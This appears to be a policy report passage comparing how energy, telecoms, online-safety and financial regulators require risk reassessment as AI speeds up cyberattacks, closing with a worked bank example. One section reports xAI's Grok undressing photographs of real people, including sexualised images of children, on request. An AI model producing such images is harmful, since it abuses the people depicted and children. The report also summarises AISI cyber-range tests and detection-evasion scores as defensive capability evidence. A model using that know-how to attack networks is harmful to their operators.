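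A bank under New York's rule would have to ask whether that swap had materially changed its risk. A utility could pass its CIP-010 audit without asking that question, because the baseline has no entry for a model's behaviour. It could add the model's version to its own records and have the supplier agree to report changes, but the standard's list doesn't require either.

Auditors have started to look at AI under the other standards. In 2026 FERC staff flagged access by AI tools under CIP-004-7, which governs who may access protected systems and information, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*.

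### Seventy days to deal with a patch

CIP-007 covers the day-to-day security of the same systems, including patches. A utility must identify where it gets its security patches and, at least once every 35 calendar days, evaluate which newly released patches apply to its systems. According to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), the utility must apply the patch, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan within 35 days of completing the evaluation.

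Suppose a utility finishes an evaluation on the morning of 1 March and a supplier releases a patch that afternoon. The next evaluation is due by 5 April, and the utility has until 10 May to act on it. The longest compliant delay is therefore 35 + 35 = 70 days.

The 70-day limit applies only to deciding how to handle a flaw. A utility that can't patch, perhaps because the system has to keep running until a planned outage, may instead write a mitigation plan, for example to disconnect the system from other networks. The utility sets the plan's end date, and a senior manager can approve an extension, so a flaw can remain unpatched for much longer than 70 days without a violation.

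The 70 days also exclude the time spent writing a patch. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2023) explains that the requirement applies only to flaws for which somebody has released a security patch. If a supplier took 60 days to write the patch, remediation could come as late as 130 days after the flaw's discovery.

Attackers now need far less time than this. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), Siemens Energy estimates that AI needs 15 minutes to exploit a weakness. The company supplies equipment and services to utilities, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But even if attackers needed a hundred times as long, about 25 hours, they would still have 69 days to spare.

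The comparison does exaggerate the danger to a well-run utility. An attacker usually has to get through other defences before reaching a grid control system, and many flaws can't be exploited without that access. Patching in a hurry is also risky, because a faulty update to a control system could cut off power. Utilities may patch much sooner than the standard requires, but one that takes the full 70 days to act on a dangerous flaw still passes its audit.

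CIP-007 names no product, and it will apply to patches for software that doesn't exist yet. But a 35-day cycle makes sense only if attackers usually need weeks to exploit a newly published flaw, or can't get in at all. The requirement doesn't make anyone check whether this is still true. New York's "timely" standard for financial firms tightens as attackers speed up, but utilities still have 35 days.

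The fixed period is also the same however serious the flaw is. A critic writing on Energy Central objects that a utility must patch or mitigate every applicable flaw, even if it poses almost no risk, and so has less time for the flaws that matter. This problem has grown with the rise in published vulnerabilities since April 2026, because utilities have more patches to evaluate and the standard gives them no reason to fix the dangerous flaws first.

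Utilities also need to check the enforcement date of CIP-007-7 to know which version of the standard applies. NERC wrote it to succeed CIP-007-6, which Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that audit utilities, was still teaching in February 2026.

### Ofgem's guidance

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has relied on broad duties. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (May 2025) advises companies on governance, risk and the skills their staff need. It relies on existing energy law and adds no binding rule. Ofgem calls it "good practice guidance, which we encourage the sector to adopt".

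Companies' main legal duties on cyber security are therefore in the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. These require operators of essential services to manage the risks to their systems with measures appropriate to the risk, having regard to "the state of the art". A British network company that takes 70 days to patch a serious flaw breaks no fixed deadline, but it would have to explain why 70 days was appropriate when attackers need hours to exploit the flaw. CIP-007 does not require an American utility to justify the delay in this way.

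Guidance is easier to revise than a binding standard. In the outcome of its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* (2024), Ofgem promised to keep both the guidance and the existing framework under review. It published a second version of the guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), a year after the first because companies had moved beyond early pilots. The new version adds a practice on explaining AI decisions and includes appendices on AI suppliers and cyber security. NERC could not have changed the 35 days as easily, because a new standard has to pass an industry ballot and then get FERC's approval.

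### Fixed tests against broad duties

Fixed tests are much easier to audit than a duty to keep up with the state of the art. To check the patch rule, an auditor needs the dates of the last evaluation, the next evaluation and the utility's action. To check whether a British company kept up with the state of the art, an inspector has to know what good security looked like at the time, and the company can hire an expert who disagrees. Small utilities can also plan around a deadline.

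However, a breach that can be counted is not necessarily dangerous. AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software, reports that CIP-007 is the most violated NERC standard year after year, and says utilities are either leaving security gaps or documenting their work poorly. An auditor treats a harmless patch evaluated on day 36 as a violation but a dangerous one installed on day 70 as compliant.

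The energy rules suggest that whether a fixed test goes out of date faster than a broad duty depends on what the regulator fixed. Section 50.59 fixes a set of questions about a change's effects, such as whether an accident becomes more frequent. An owner can still apply those questions to an AI assistant 27 years later, although they are hard to answer. CIP-007 fixes a number, and the right number depends on how fast attackers work.

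In its July proposal, the NRC similarly argued that many of its own limits on temperature, pressure and dose reflect the "state of knowledge and technology" when it wrote them. But a metal's melting point stays the same while engineers' knowledge of it improves. Attackers improve deliberately, so a limit that depends on their abilities is likely to become wrong sooner, and to be too lax when it does.

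Naming the technology in the eight criteria would have been worse, because the name can change. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*. The criteria use neither term, so they needed no edit.

The best arrangement is probably a fixed deadline combined with a duty to act sooner when the risk calls for it. Auditors would still have dates to check, and a utility could no longer justify a slow response to a dangerous flaw by citing the deadline. To keep the deadline from becoming outdated again, the regulator would also need to review it on a set date, or whenever measurements of attackers' speed changed by more than a stated amount.

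A utility can do much of this without waiting for NERC. If it evaluated patches every week and fixed serious flaws within seven days, its longest delay for those flaws would fall from 70 days to 14. Its auditor would record the same result if it took the full 70 days.

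## Assessing risk before a change goes live: telecoms and online services

British telecoms law already combines a fixed period with a duty to act sooner. When a supplier releases a security patch, a carrier must install it within a time that suits the severity of the flaw. If the carrier thinks it needs more than 14 days, someone senior enough must make that decision and record the reason in writing. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can then check whether the carrier took longer than 14 days and, if so, read why.

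The patch rule is in the Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022, made under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. The Act requires anyone who runs a public network or service to identify and reduce the risks of security compromises, and to prepare for compromises that still happen. Ofcom can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover for breaching these duties.

Carriers must also review their security measures regularly, taking account of developments that affect their risks. At least once every 12 months, they must assess in writing the overall risk of a security compromise over the next 12 months. Neither duty depends on a material change, so the argument in New York over whose technology counts does not arise for British carriers.

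The yearly assessment can still go out of date quickly, as a bank's can. A carrier that wrote one in January 2026 had to take Claude Mythos Preview into account in its regular reviews from April, but it did not have to write a new assessment until the following January. Like DORA's continuous duty, the regular review has no particular date for an inspector to check. The regulations also help by requiring tests that imitate, as far as possible, the techniques an attacker might use. A carrier whose testers still work without AI models is probably testing against outdated techniques.

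In the EU, the second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) requires carriers to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and leaves each country to write its own law. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds more precise rules for certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres, search engines and social networks. They must review their risk assessments at least once a year, after significant incidents, and when there are significant changes "to operations or risks". This wording is clearer than New York's about which changes count, since a model that helps attackers changes a cloud provider's risks even if the provider's operations stay the same. The businesses must also test and assess changes to their own software and hardware before making them.

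The precise rules do not cover carriers because NIS2 required the Commission to write them for the digital businesses but made them optional for others. A cloud provider and a phone company may run the same model of router, but only the cloud provider is subject to an EU-wide clause on when to reassess risk.

### Salt Typhoon and a duty that lasted ten months

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American carriers. By the end of December the White House had counted nine breached carriers. The hackers took records of who called whom, obtained the content of some calls, and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

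The hackers did not need new techniques. In one case, according to the White House, a single administrator account gave access to more than 100,000 routers. In August 2025 the US National Security Agency and its foreign partners reported that the group was successfully exploiting publicly known flaws, and that they had not seen it use an unknown one. Faster patching and tighter control of accounts would have made the hackers' work much harder.

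The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, responded on 16 January 2025 with a ruling under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 statute that makes carriers build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. The FCC held that section 105 also obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. The ruling took effect at once but set no timetable for reviewing risks. The FCC left that to a separate proposal, under which carriers would have to write plans for managing cyber risk, keep them up to date and certify each year that they had done so.

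On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC voted two to one to cancel the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority argued that the earlier FCC had misread the statute, and that carriers had already agreed to patch faster, review who had access to their systems and search for intruders.

The legal objection is serious. Section 105 is about who may switch on a wiretap inside a carrier's premises, and it is hard to read into it a duty to secure the entire network. A court might have struck the ruling down anyway. The point about voluntary work is weaker, since a carrier can stop whenever the cost becomes inconvenient and auditors have no standard to hold it to. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, made much the same objection.

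Both the old FCC and the new one accepted that the threat had grown, but they disagreed about whether the law allowed them to require a response. Britain's duties rest on an Act that Parliament passed for the purpose, whereas the American duty rested on a new reading of an old law and lasted ten months. After the reversal, carriers still had to protect customers' records and report breaches, but when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview four and a half months later, the FCC could no longer rely on a general duty of network security.

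### Assessing a new feature before launch

Ofcom also enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to services where users share content with each other, to search engines and to pornography sites. Section 9 requires the provider of a service to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content on it. Before making any "significant change" to the design or operation of the service, the provider must carry out a further assessment of that change. Section 11 has a matching duty to assess risks to children.

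A requirement to assess risk before a change is easy to audit, because an auditor just has to check that the assessment predates the launch. But it only suits changes the provider makes itself. For external changes, section 9 requires the provider to keep its assessment up to date, including when Ofcom significantly alters its published risk profiles for that kind of service. Ofcom can therefore prompt a whole industry to reassess by revising those profiles, much as a financial supervisor can under DORA.

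The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar clause for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, at least once a year and before deploying any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The DSA's threshold, like New York's, depends on the effect on risk, while the British one depends on the significance of the change. "Critical" also sounds like a higher bar than "significant", so a feature could need a new assessment under the British rules but not under the DSA.

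Unlike the FDA's rules for medical devices, neither law makes the provider wait for the regulator's response before launching a change. A platform can launch on the same day it finishes its assessment.

### Grok and the missing assessment

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. Grok posted the resulting images on X, where other users could see them. Computer Weekly reported on a study by the research group AI Forensics, which looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". The figure doesn't measure how many images were illegal, but the study does show when the surge happened. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated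 that 23,000 of Grok's images sexualised children.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). It suspected X of breaching its duties, including the duty "to carry out an updated risk assessment before making any significant changes", both for illegal content and for children. It was also examining whether X had kept illegal images away from users and taken them down quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

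The Commission followed two weeks later, asking whether X had prepared an "ad hoc risk assessment report" on Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", a stronger statement than any Ofcom had made in writing about the missing assessment. The Digital Services Act provisions at issue include Article 34, on assessing risks, and Article 35, on reducing them (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*).

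Both regulators have to settle which change X should have assessed. X has offered Grok in various forms since 2024, including for generating images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Britain's duty to assess illegal content took effect in March 2025, so X could not have breached it by first introducing Grok. Ofcom would need a later change, and the obvious candidate is the ability to alter photographs of real people on request. According to the law firm Katten's note *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, Ofcom is asking whether X assessed the risk before "introducing or modifying" Grok.

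Photo editing made it possible to abuse an identifiable person, which a tool for drawing imaginary people mostly does not. X could therefore make only a weak argument that editing was a small addition to a tool that already made pictures. But a provider that launches a feature in stages could use the same argument to claim that no single stage was significant. Ofcom can also avoid this problem by relying on X's duty, from March 2025, to have a suitable and sufficient assessment of the whole service, which included an image generator.

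The DSA's duties are older, and outsiders can check some of the results because platforms must publish their yearly reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its dissemination as a "low risk item". When X wrote the earliest report, there would have been little of Grok to assess, but that does not explain the omission from the later ones.

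X may argue that Grok is a separate product and falls outside the assessment. Vergnolle studied how the two businesses and systems are connected and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA requires a platform to include in its assessment. If the Commission decides otherwise, a platform could avoid the pre-launch duty by having a sister company supply the risky feature.

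Outsiders in Britain could not have done this research as easily. MLex pointed out in January that the Online Safety Act relies heavily on risk assessments but does not make clear what happens to them.

### Eleven months without a decision

| Date | What happened | Days from 25 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | The Commission sends X questions about Grok | 97 before |
| 25 December | AI Forensics' sample of posts begins | 0 |
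| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | 18 |
| 15 January | Ofcom reports that X has restricted Grok | 21 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its investigation | 32 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case and makes no findings | 293 |
| 3 December | The Commission's case is still undecided | 343 |

Ofcom opened its case very fast for a regulator, but still 18 days into the surge. The duty to assess a change exists to prevent harm, yet neither regulator's procedure had a step at which it would have seen X's assessment, or noticed that there wasn't one, before users got the feature. The Commission came closest when, according to IT-Online, it sent X a request for information about Grok in September, three months before the surge. The request shows that the Commission was already worried about the chatbot,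 but such a request does not stop a company from adding features.

X changed Grok long before any regulator reached a decision. Ofcom called the restrictions "a welcome development" but kept its case open, which was sensible because the fix was incomplete. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users wrote that the people shown had not consented. In February, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled.

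On 14 October Ofcom set aside the children's duties in the case for the time being, including the children's risk assessment. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that its staff had found age-restricted pornography open to some accounts that had not proved their age. The fault had no direct link to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately. Ofcom made no findings on the children's duties and may return to them. The illegal-content assessment remains in the case, so Ofcom could still rule on the "significant change" clause. Before finding that X broke the law, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond. It hopes to publish another update before the end of 2026.

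Other cases suggest that an eleven-month wait isn't unusual. On 3 December 2026, 31 months after opening proceedings, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports. The scams continued even though Meta reassessed the risk every year, at least on paper.

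A case can continue in court after the Commission decides it. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation into other breaches of the DSA, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is asking an EU court to annul the decision, with the US Justice Department's support (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A regulator that expects a similar challenge over Grok has reason to build its case slowly, and the company can keep its product on the market in the meantime.

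Regulators can get risk assessments improved by threatening a formal case as well as by opening one. Ofcom had grounds for enforcement after it read an assessment from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that seemed to misrepresent the risks on the service. Instead, it gave Snap a last opportunity to correct the assessment (Ofcom, *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*). This is probably quicker than a formal case, provided the regulator asks to see the assessment. Ofcom has also opened formal cases against larger companies, including one on 6 October about Meta's risk assessments (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

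Ofcom has asked for a faster way to act in emergencies. At present it can ask a court to have a site blocked or cut off from payment providers, normally only while the breach continues. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote in a letter to a House of Lords committee that a court-led process does not allow "particularly speedy action", and suggested a new power to order a provider to take interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). The DSA already lets the Commission impose interim measures. Ofcom has a similar power over telecoms networks, where it can direct a carrier to take interim steps when it suspects a breach of the security duties and a compromise has happened or is imminent. With such a power over online services, Ofcom could have ordered the editing of real people's photographs switched off in early January while it looked for the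 missing assessment.

### The same model in another app

The Online Safety Act covered Grok on X because users there could see each other's pictures. Grok also has its own app, and Ofcom (2026) announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in that app. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people talk only to the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom was still considering whether Grok's app had broken the Act's rules on age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into the companies behind X and Grok the same day.

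A duty to assess "significant changes" to a service therefore depends on what counts as a regulated service. xAI could make the same change to Grok in both places and have to assess it in only one. The EU has since moved closer to covering chatbots directly. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA's rules for the largest services. OpenAI will have to assess critical new functions of ChatGPT before launch, under a clause that does not mention AI models.

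### Why networks are harder

Network supervisors can use only some of this. X itself changed Grok and knew the launch date, so a duty to assess risk before launch makes sense. Carriers learned of Salt Typhoon after the intruders were inside their networks, so a duty to assess beforehand would not have helped, however it was worded. Carriers need the regular reviews that the British regulations require, and a way to bring those reviews forward when the threat rises sharply.

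The harm from Grok was also public. Journalists could see the images and researchers could count them within days, so Ofcom did not need to rely on X to learn of it. By contrast, a spy inside a phone network tries to stay hidden, and carriers and governments have good reasons to keep the details secret. A network supervisor that waits for visible harm, as the online regulators in effect did with Grok, may wait for years.

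Repairs also take longer in telecoms than in online services. X announced restrictions on Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. A carrier that finds thousands of old routers unsafe has to replace them while keeping emergency calls running, and the government's 2022 code of practice gave the largest British carriers until 2028 to finish the hardest measures. Assessing a network's risks late therefore does more harm, because it delays the start of a long job.

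The duty to assess before launch would carry over well to the risky changes that carriers make themselves. On 8 July 2022 the Canadian carrier Rogers removed a filter from its routers while upgrading its core network, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many of them including access to emergency calls. The consultancy Xona Partners investigated for Canada's telecoms regulator and found that Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk. After the early phases went well, the company's risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating to "low" for the sixth of seven phases, in which Rogers removed the filter. Rogers had therefore assessed the change before it went live, but the assessment was wrong. A carrier that gives an AI agent control of its routers one step at a time could make the same mistake if it treats each uneventful step as evidence that the next one is safe.

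## Carrying out a reassessment: a worked example for a bank

Suppose a mid-sized British bank has 800,000 customers, its own data centre and a mobile app that a supplier runs for it. On Monday 7 December 2026 an AI developer announces a model that it describes as better at breaking into computer networks than any earlier model. The bank hasn't bought the model and doesn't plan to. It last did a full reassessment in May 2026, after the British authorities' joint statement on frontier AI. Its next annual reassessment is due on 10 May 2027.

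The bank, the new model and every figure about the bank's own systems are imaginary. The evidence about attackers is real.

### Monday: log the event

On the day of the announcement, a security analyst takes ten minutes to open an entry in the bank's risk log and record the time, the developer's claims and the name of the person who will look into them.

The analyst can't follow every release, so the bank keeps a short list of sources to check each morning. It includes suppliers' release notes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. It also includes the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a voluntary body of financial firms and authorities that the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance co-chair. In the joint statement, the FCA and its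 partners told firms to keep up with what the NCSC and CMORG publish.

### Tuesday: write down the decision

Nobody outside the developer has tested the new model yet. The bank can still decide whether its risk has changed materially, because it compares the current risk with its last full assessment, in May, and a lot has happened since then.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and contains weaknesses that its designers planted. No publicly released model had finished it before April 2026. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. It published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table combines figures on the first range from Crisanto and colleagues with figures on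 the second from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
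| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and the network had no security staff watching it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). But the NCSC also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

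The bank's analysis is newer than that. In May, however, the bank assumed that only a skilled team could take over a network like its own, and only through a known weakness that somebody had left open. Zero Energy undermines both assumptions, so the change is material even if Monday's model turns out to be no better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The chief information security officer writes this down:

> As of 11:00 on 8 December 2026, the new model announced on 7 December has not been independently tested. It affects the assumption in our full assessment of May 2026 that an attacker needs a skilled team and a known, unrepaired weakness. We judge the change material because of AISI's test results and the NCSC's advice, both dated 1 December. We do not know whether the new model is more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, but our decision does not depend on this. The full reassessment is due on 22 December,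 and urgent repairs start today. We have agreed this with the chief risk officer.

If the officer had decided the change was immaterial, the note would need the same entries, plus a description of what evidence would reverse the decision.

### Work out how long the bank has

Developers can monitor and ban the users of a closed model, but not those of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Attackers can also remove its safeguards. The bank therefore needs to know when an open-weight model might match the closed ones.

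AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so an open-weight model could match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The bank plans for the earliest date, Monday 15 March, which gives it 14 weeks.

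That date is only a rough guide. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, stalled on average about a third of the way through The Last Ones. But GPT-6 Astra, which came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, also beat Zero Energy, so the lag may have started earlier. The NCSC expects comparable open models during 2027.

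In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, to exploit familiar weaknesses. So the bank has until March to prepare for the most capable attackers, but should fix its ordinary weaknesses now.

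### Redo the attack scenarios

The bank's main scenario in May was a criminal gang that spends two weeks working towards the payments system, which gives staff plenty of chances to notice. In the new scenario, one person points an AI agent at an unpatched remote-access server at the bank at 7 p.m. on a Friday. At the median pace in AISI's test, the agent controls the network by 10:24 on Saturday morning. At the pace of the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, it does so shortly after midnight.

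The bank begins the scenario with an unpatched server because Verizon found that unpatched flaws are now attackers' most common way in. Crisanto and colleagues report that these flaws accounted for 31% of breaches and stolen passwords for 13%. A lone attacker is also realistic. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of two commercial AI systems, both older than Mythos Preview, and took more than 150 gigabytes of data.

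The cost of an attack no longer rules anybody out. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that an attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, assuming about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI put a test run of the same length at only about $85 on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the gap may come from the discounts that developers give when a model rereads the same text, but the bank doesn't need to resolve it. Even the highest estimate is small next to what a criminal could steal from a bank, and the figure for Zero Energy is only $168.

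The bank also adds a scenario in which an attacker combines several flaws, none of them serious alone. In an AISI experiment, a frontier model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user of a system reach other users' data. This cost under £150, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack. A bank that rates its weaknesses one at a time may judge each weakness in such a chain to be minor and fix none of them.

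### Compare controls with the attacker's speed

For each changed assumption, the team has to name the control that relied on it and check whether that control still works. Many firms would only raise the likelihood of a serious attack from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale and turn the entry in the risk register from amber to red. That would make the register more accurate without changing the bank's defences.

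Breakout time is the time an attacker needs to move from the first computer to others on the same network. It averaged 29 minutes for criminal attacks in 2025, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike that Crisanto and colleagues cite. Attackers were 65% faster than the year before, so the 2024 average was about 48 minutes. At the bank, the monitoring software takes 5 minutes to raise an alert, an analyst takes 20 minutes to get to it, and a manager takes 15 minutes to approve cutting off the computer. The total of 40 minutes was fast enough for the average attacker in 2024 but is 11 minutes too slow for the average attacker in 2025.

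Removing the manager's approval brings the total down to 25 minutes. That is faster than the average attacker, but many attackers are faster than average, and the average is a 2025 figure that predates Mythos Preview. So the bank lets its software disconnect staff laptops and ordinary servers as soon as it raises an alert, which will sometimes cut off an employee who has done nothing wrong. For payment servers, an analyst on duty day and night makes the decision, because disconnecting one by mistake would itself stop payments.

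Detection is a good place to spend money because there is only weak evidence that models have got better at evading it. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 52% on evading detection and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws in its tests, compared with 51% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did not break into fully hardened targets.

The mobile app is harder to assess because the supplier runs it. When the bank asks about security, the supplier sends a letter about its "robust controls" and a security certificate from March 2026. The letter contains only assurances, and the certificate predates Mythos Preview. Better evidence would be the dates when the supplier fixed three named flaws, the report of an independent test done since November, or a joint exercise in which the app fails and both companies have to restore it. If the supplier provides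 none of these, the bank should record the app's security as unknown and plan for customers to use the website and branches instead.

### Count the repairs

The bank's scanners and testers find 40 serious weaknesses a week, and staff take 30 days on average to repair one. About 171 are therefore open at any moment (40 a week × 30/7 weeks). These figures, like the others for the bank, are illustrative.

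Now suppose that findings triple to 120 a week. This is a guess, but a reasonable one. In May, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warned of a coming surge of patches. By November, the NCSC's chief executive was saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project (which maintains the core of a widely used operating system) had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Many of those flaws will be in software that the bank doesn't run, so it should replace the guess with its own scan results as soon as it has them.

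If staff still repair 40 a week, the backlog grows by 80 a week. The table shows how many would be open on 15 March, 14 weeks later, for different repair capacities.

| Repairs a week | Weekly change in the backlog | Open on 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +80 | 1,291 |
| 80 | +40 | 731 |
| 120 | 0 | 171 |
| 130 | −10 | 31 |

Without extra capacity, a weakness added to the back of the queue on 15 March waits about 32 weeks for repair (1,291 ÷ 40). Doubling capacity only halves the rate at which the backlog grows. At 120 repairs a week, the backlog stays at 171, and each weakness is open for about 10 days instead of 30 because staff work through the same queue three times as fast.

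The bank could instead shorten its repair target from 30 days to seven. CMORG advised in June that repair times may have to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). A shorter target helps if most of the 30 days is spent waiting, for example for a monthly maintenance slot or a committee's approval. With 40 findings a week, moving to weekly slots could cut the number of open findings from 171 to 40 without new staff. But if the bank gets 120 findings a week and can repair only 40, a seven-day target just makes most of the repairs late.

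The bank can also reduce the number of repairs it needs to make. The NCSC's first piece of advice in December was to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. If a third of the bank's findings concern old systems that it can switch off or disconnect, 80 a week are left to repair.

The bank combines these measures, but it needs four weeks to hire contractors and disconnect the old systems. By then the backlog has grown to 171 + 4 × 80 = 491 findings. To average seven days per repair with 80 new findings a week, the bank must reduce the backlog to about 80. With ten weeks left, it needs to make about 121 repairs a week, 80 for new findings and 41 to reduce the backlog. If it had kept the old systems, it would need 157. The bank can now use its estimate of the open-weight lag to budget for staff.

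An average of seven days is still too slow for weaknesses that attackers can reach from the internet. The NCSC wants these patched "within hours (rather than days)", so the bank fixes them first, even if other weaknesses are older.

### Repair faster without causing outages

Suppose one change in 500 interrupts a service. At 40 changes a week, the bank has an outage about every 12 weeks. At 121 a week, it has one about every four weeks, or every two weeks if hurried staff skip half their tests and the failure rate doubles. If the bank counts only the attacks its plan prevents, it leaves out these outages. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

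The bank limits the damage a faulty patch can do by installing each patch on a few machines first, waiting an hour, and keeping a tested way to undo it. For a dangerous flaw in an internet-facing system, it shortens the wait but doesn't skip it. It also announces more planned downtime. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a global association of financial firms, which argues that firms and supervisors should accept planned downtime for faster patching as a sign of responsible practice. That's probably right, but daytime downtime can stop customers from making payments, so the bank schedules what it can at night.

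The bank can't patch some of its systems. Its oldest payments system runs on software whose maker no longer exists, so the bank puts it on a separate network that only two computers can reach.

### Test recovery

Because some attacks will succeed anyway, the bank runs an exercise on 16 December. A senior NCSC official, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, called running exercises the single most useful thing an organisation can do.

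The bank's impact tolerance for payments is 24 hours. The exercise assumes that an attacker controls every administrator account, which is roughly how the Zero Energy runs ended. Staff take 31 hours to rebuild the payments service from backups on clean machines. They lose nine of those hours because the passwords for the backups are stored on the network the attacker supposedly controls. The bank moves a copy of the passwords offline and repeats the exercise in January, when the rebuild takes 21 hours.

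The first result matters more than the second because it shows that, until January, the bank couldn't have met the FCA's requirement to stay within its tolerance in this scenario. The bank should tell its supervisor in December rather than wait until it has a better result to report.

### Report to the board

On 22 December the board gets two pages. The first compares a few figures from May with their current values, such as the minutes needed to isolate a computer, the hours needed to restore payments, and the median time between a supplier releasing a patch and the bank installing it on an internet-facing system. KBY Technologies expects boards to start asking for the last figure soon. The second lists the decisions only the board can make: whether to pay for contractors, whether to accept more planned downtime, and whether to replace the old payments system or accept the risk of keeping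 it.

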